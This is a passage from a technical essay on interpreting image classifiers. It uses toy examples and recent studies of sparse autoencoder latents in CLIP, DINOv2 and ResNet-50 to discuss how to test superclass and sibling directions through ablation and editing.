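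In the four-class example, the contrasts x, y and z reproduce the average cat, dog, car and truck exactly, and so do four features, one for each class mean. A sparse autoencoder would favour the four features, because each average image then needs one active latent instead of two. But the flat classifier computes its logits from x, y and z.

Real dictionaries depend on such choices too. Their latents change with dictionary size, and the sparsity penalty can create exceptions that the network does not have. Even a correctly chosen latent can receive the wrong name. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) studied latents in CLIP's image encoder by inserting selected patches and measuring how much of a latent's activation returned. Patches chosen by attribution restored more than the patches where the latent was most active. A latent can therefore be active at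 one patch because of what is in other patches.

A description can still be useful if it doesn't list the steps of the computation. A software tester who knows that a program treats all negative numbers alike can test a few of them without reading the code. Similarly, four class features describe how the flat classifier treats ordinary cats, dogs, cars and trucks. They help much less with an unusual mixture such as (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), where the answer depends on how the classifier adds its evidence.

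This defence succeeds if the description predicts something that wasn't used to build it. Carter and colleagues' experiment with the baseball and the grey whale met this standard, even though nobody had shown that the detector behind it was a basic step in the network's computation. Claiming that a network "contains a dog feature" requires more evidence than claiming that it often treats dogs alike.

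### Removing the superclass and adding the sibling

If a network uses a superclass direction, removing it should cause confusion across superclasses while siblings remain distinguishable. In the flat four-class classifier, setting x to zero has this effect on the average cat:

| Value of x | Cat's logit | Dog's logit | Car's and truck's logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

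The cat's lead over the dog stays at 0.5, but its lead over the vehicles falls from 2.25 to 0.25. The classifier still labels the average cat correctly, but a small disturbance is now more likely to change the label to a vehicle than to a dog. A researcher should therefore count errors over many photographs and, for each photograph of a dog, check whether the correct breed still has the highest logit among the dog breeds.

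The staged classifier first checks whether x is positive, so it would label every animal a vehicle once x reaches zero. The flat classifier also uses x, so setting x to zero doesn't by itself show which one the network resembles. Lowering x gradually below zero could, because the flat classifier switches the average cat to a vehicle only at −0.125, and a cat with a y value of 2 only at −0.5. In the flat classifier, strong evidence for the class can compensate for weak evidence for the superclass.

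An experiment that removes the superclass direction needs two controls. The researcher should separately remove directions that separate random groups of classes, matched for size and for how much activation they remove, to measure how much damage any such edit does. If removing the superclass direction has no effect, the researcher should train a new probe on the edited activations, since the superclass may still be readable along another direction.

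Exclusion calls for the opposite edit, adding a sibling's distinctive part. Suppose a researcher adds a spaniel's snout to a photograph of a setter without covering the setter. The target's score has to be compared with classes other than the spaniel, as these invented logits show:

| Photograph | Setter | Spaniel | Poodle | Fireboat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Snout supports only "spaniel" | 5 | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
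| Snout also counts against "setter" | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| All logits 0.5 lower than in the second row | 4.5 | 5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The setter becomes less probable in every edited row because the spaniel's logit rises relative to the setter's. The setter's logit also falls relative to the poodle's and the fireboat's, but only in the third. In the last row, its logit falls by the same amount without any exclusion. The poodle is included because a snout is also evidence for dogs in general, which could raise the setter's logit relative to the fireboat's and hide a penalty specific to the setter. An object of similar size would serve as a control, as in the test with the dog and the car.

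### Edits to vision models

Some recent experiments make one half of these comparisons. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) edited single latents in a 24,576-latent dictionary for CLIP's image encoder. After each edit, they added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the result. When they suppressed a latent for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

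The edit erased a distinction between similar birds, but the answer was still a bird, which is the converse of removing a superclass. In a second example, Stevens and colleagues suppressed a latent for sand in DINOv2. A classifier that labels each part of a picture then labeled the sandy parts "earth" or "water", and its other labels hardly changed. They chose such latents by hand and mostly report individual pictures, so their evidence doesn't show how often edits work this cleanly.

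CLIP may classify a photograph as a tiger because the word "tiger" is written on it. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set 495 latents associated with writing to zero, about 1% of the dictionary, and measured the effects over whole datasets. Accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading words rose from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the network uses the suppressed information and can still make most other distinctions without it.

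Other properties were harder to separate. CLIP tends to confuse hair colour with gender in a collection of celebrity portraits. Suppressing latents for blond hair raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 77.8% to 81.1%. For birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose at best from 22.4% to 24.6%. When Joseph and colleagues accepted somewhat lower accuracy in the other groups, it reached 86.7% for the portraits and 36.6% for the birds.

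Many latents have little effect when edited alone. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents on a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. He chose eight latents for parts such as landing gear and cabin windows, and took the 50 patches that activated each one most. He then either blurred the area around the patch or set the latent to zero throughout the image:

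| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the patch | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur a random area in the same image | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the chosen latent to zero | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random latent to zero | 0.00 | 0% |

The latents pointed to image regions that matter, but none decided a prediction by itself. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several latents. Blurring removes everything in the region, including parts the latent's name doesn't cover, while zeroing one latent may leave others that carry almost the same information. The true figure for landing gear is probably between 0% and 22%.

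Deleting many latents avoids this problem but is less specific. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that zeroing or reversing the most active latents sharply lowers a vision transformer's accuracy. Since these latents supply much of the activation, accuracy would probably drop sharply whatever they represented.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, came closest to measuring both levels of a hierarchy. For each class they studied, they broke a ResNet-50's penultimate activations into ten directions with no negative entries. They removed a direction u of length 1 from an activation vector a by computing

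a′ = a − (a · u)u

For pairs such as beagle and English foxhound, they removed the two directions that most affected the difference between the two logits. They compared the change in this difference with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against all other classes:

specificity = change for the pair / (change for the pair + change for the broad contrast)

A score of 0.5 means that both changed equally. For beagle and foxhound, specificity was lower when the broad contrast was "dog" or "carnivore" than when it was a wider category. So the directions that best separated the two breeds also carried general evidence for dogs, which counts against a clean division into a superclass part and a breed part.

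The method may cause some of this overlap. The directions come from images of one class, such as beagles, and cannot contain negative entries, so each may include some of what beagles share with other dogs. Visser and colleagues also found, across 12 target classes, that specificity tended to rise for less related pairs. Part of this rise follows from the comparison itself, because the difference between a beagle's logit and a truck's already includes the difference between dogs and vehicles.

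They further divided each direction's effect into support for one class and suppression of the other. For beagle and foxhound, several important directions raised both logits. As with the output weights, subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A direction that raises "beagle" by 3 and "foxhound" by 2 therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as one that raises "beagle" by 0.5, lowers "foxhound" by 0.5 and changes every other logit by 2.5 less. The contrast between dogs and other classes doesn't depend on the amount subtracted, so it is better evidence that the two breeds share a direction.

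None of these edits adds a sibling's distinctive part and then compares the target with unrelated classes, although Hesse and colleagues' patch insertions are closer to that test. None of these studies removed a superclass direction from an ImageNet classifier and compared the number of errors within and across superclasses with the numbers for random groups.

### Activations that no photograph produces

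An edit can change a network's output by a route the network never uses on real images. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a small ReLU network. Class A produces two activation vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B produces (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network outputs A if any of three later units is active.

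The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to B's first vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A, as if the edit had worked. But the change comes entirely from the unit

ReLU(a + b − c − d)

where a to d are the four values. This unit is zero for all four natural vectors. It becomes active here because the edit made d negative, which never happens otherwise. B's second vector also switches to A, though through a unit that real examples of A can activate. Counting successful switches would miss this difference.

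Moving each edited vector to the nearest point between A's two natural vectors removes both switches. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A. It activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't classify the mean of A as A. An edited vector can therefore be close to a class mean without resembling an activation from a real input.

Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless when it doesn't affect what later layers compute. To detect harmful cases, they suggest reporting the size of the shift, checking whether an edit activates normally inactive units, and repeating the edit in different contexts.

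These risks differ between the experiments on vision models. Joseph and colleagues also tried to steer CLIP by raising one latent to 150 on every patch. In this test, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents could steer the output, and about 100 could direct nearly all the probability to one word. The researchers acknowledge that such strong edits may push activations far outside their normal range. Setting the latents for writing to zero is a more natural edit, since many photographs contain no writing.

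Subtracting the "animal" component from the activations for a photograph of a dog is less natural, because few photographs show a dog's features without an animal. The subtraction can also produce negative activations, which a ReLU would normally prevent. Replacing the animal component with its value from a photograph of a truck would keep that component in its usual range, but its combination with the dog's other features would still be unusual.

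Visser and colleagues largely avoid hidden routes because they edit the penultimate layer, after which the network only computes the logits. So their edits show how the output weights use the activations, but not how earlier layers produced them. Editing an earlier layer would test more of the computation, but it would also give an unnatural activation more ways to affect the answer.

Altered photographs have other weaknesses. Blur and pasted patches introduce textures and edges that are rare in training images, and a realistic snout may change the lighting or hide some fur. A researcher could therefore make the same change twice, once in the photograph and once in the activations. If adding a spaniel's snout and adding the corresponding direction both lower the setter's score relative to the poodle and fireboat scores, the effect is much less likely to be an artefact of blur or of activating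 a normally inactive unit.
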